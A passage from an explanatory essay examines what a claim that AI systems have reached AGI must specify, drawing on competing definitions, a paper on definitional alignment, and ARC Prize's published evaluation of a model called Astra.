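Astra probably does not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, though this is an inference because nobody has published its score. The definition requires full marks in every domain, and a model with fixed weights has no obvious way to pass the memory tests.

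Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also start each game afresh, so their ARC Prize results would not change the rows about lasting learning.

### What a claim of AGI has to state

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, which is a stronger claim than Huang's. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds under definitions based on performance but fails under those based on psychological tests or skill acquisition. Under economic definitions, the claim remains undecided without evidence that machines are replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, so the exact results are provisional. The evidence on skill acquisition has also changed greatly since then. The best competition entry the paper cites scored 24% on ARC Prize's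 private puzzles in 2025, and a year later Astra was learning ARC Prize's games more efficiently than most people.

The paper's most useful point is that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves out at least three things: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. The conditions include the tools, the harness and the amount of effort. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised almost the same questions with Information Age about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". The claim must also name the system, as the Navier–Stokes case shows.

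*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also asks who wrote the criterion, what they stand to gain, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise the criterion later. Even if a company proposes a good definition of AGI, the public has less reason to trust the verdict when the company also runs the test and announces the result.

ARC Prize's report on Astra gives enough detail for a sceptic to check its claims and dispute the choices behind them. It names the model, harness and level of reasoning effort for each score, and explains how the foundation set its human baseline. The foundation tested another organisation's model and published the results with both harnesses, including the lower score.

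A claim of AGI also needs a rule for which results would be enough. Huang's test of a $1 billion company was at least such a rule. If he had repeated it in September, his critics could have asked him to identify such a company.
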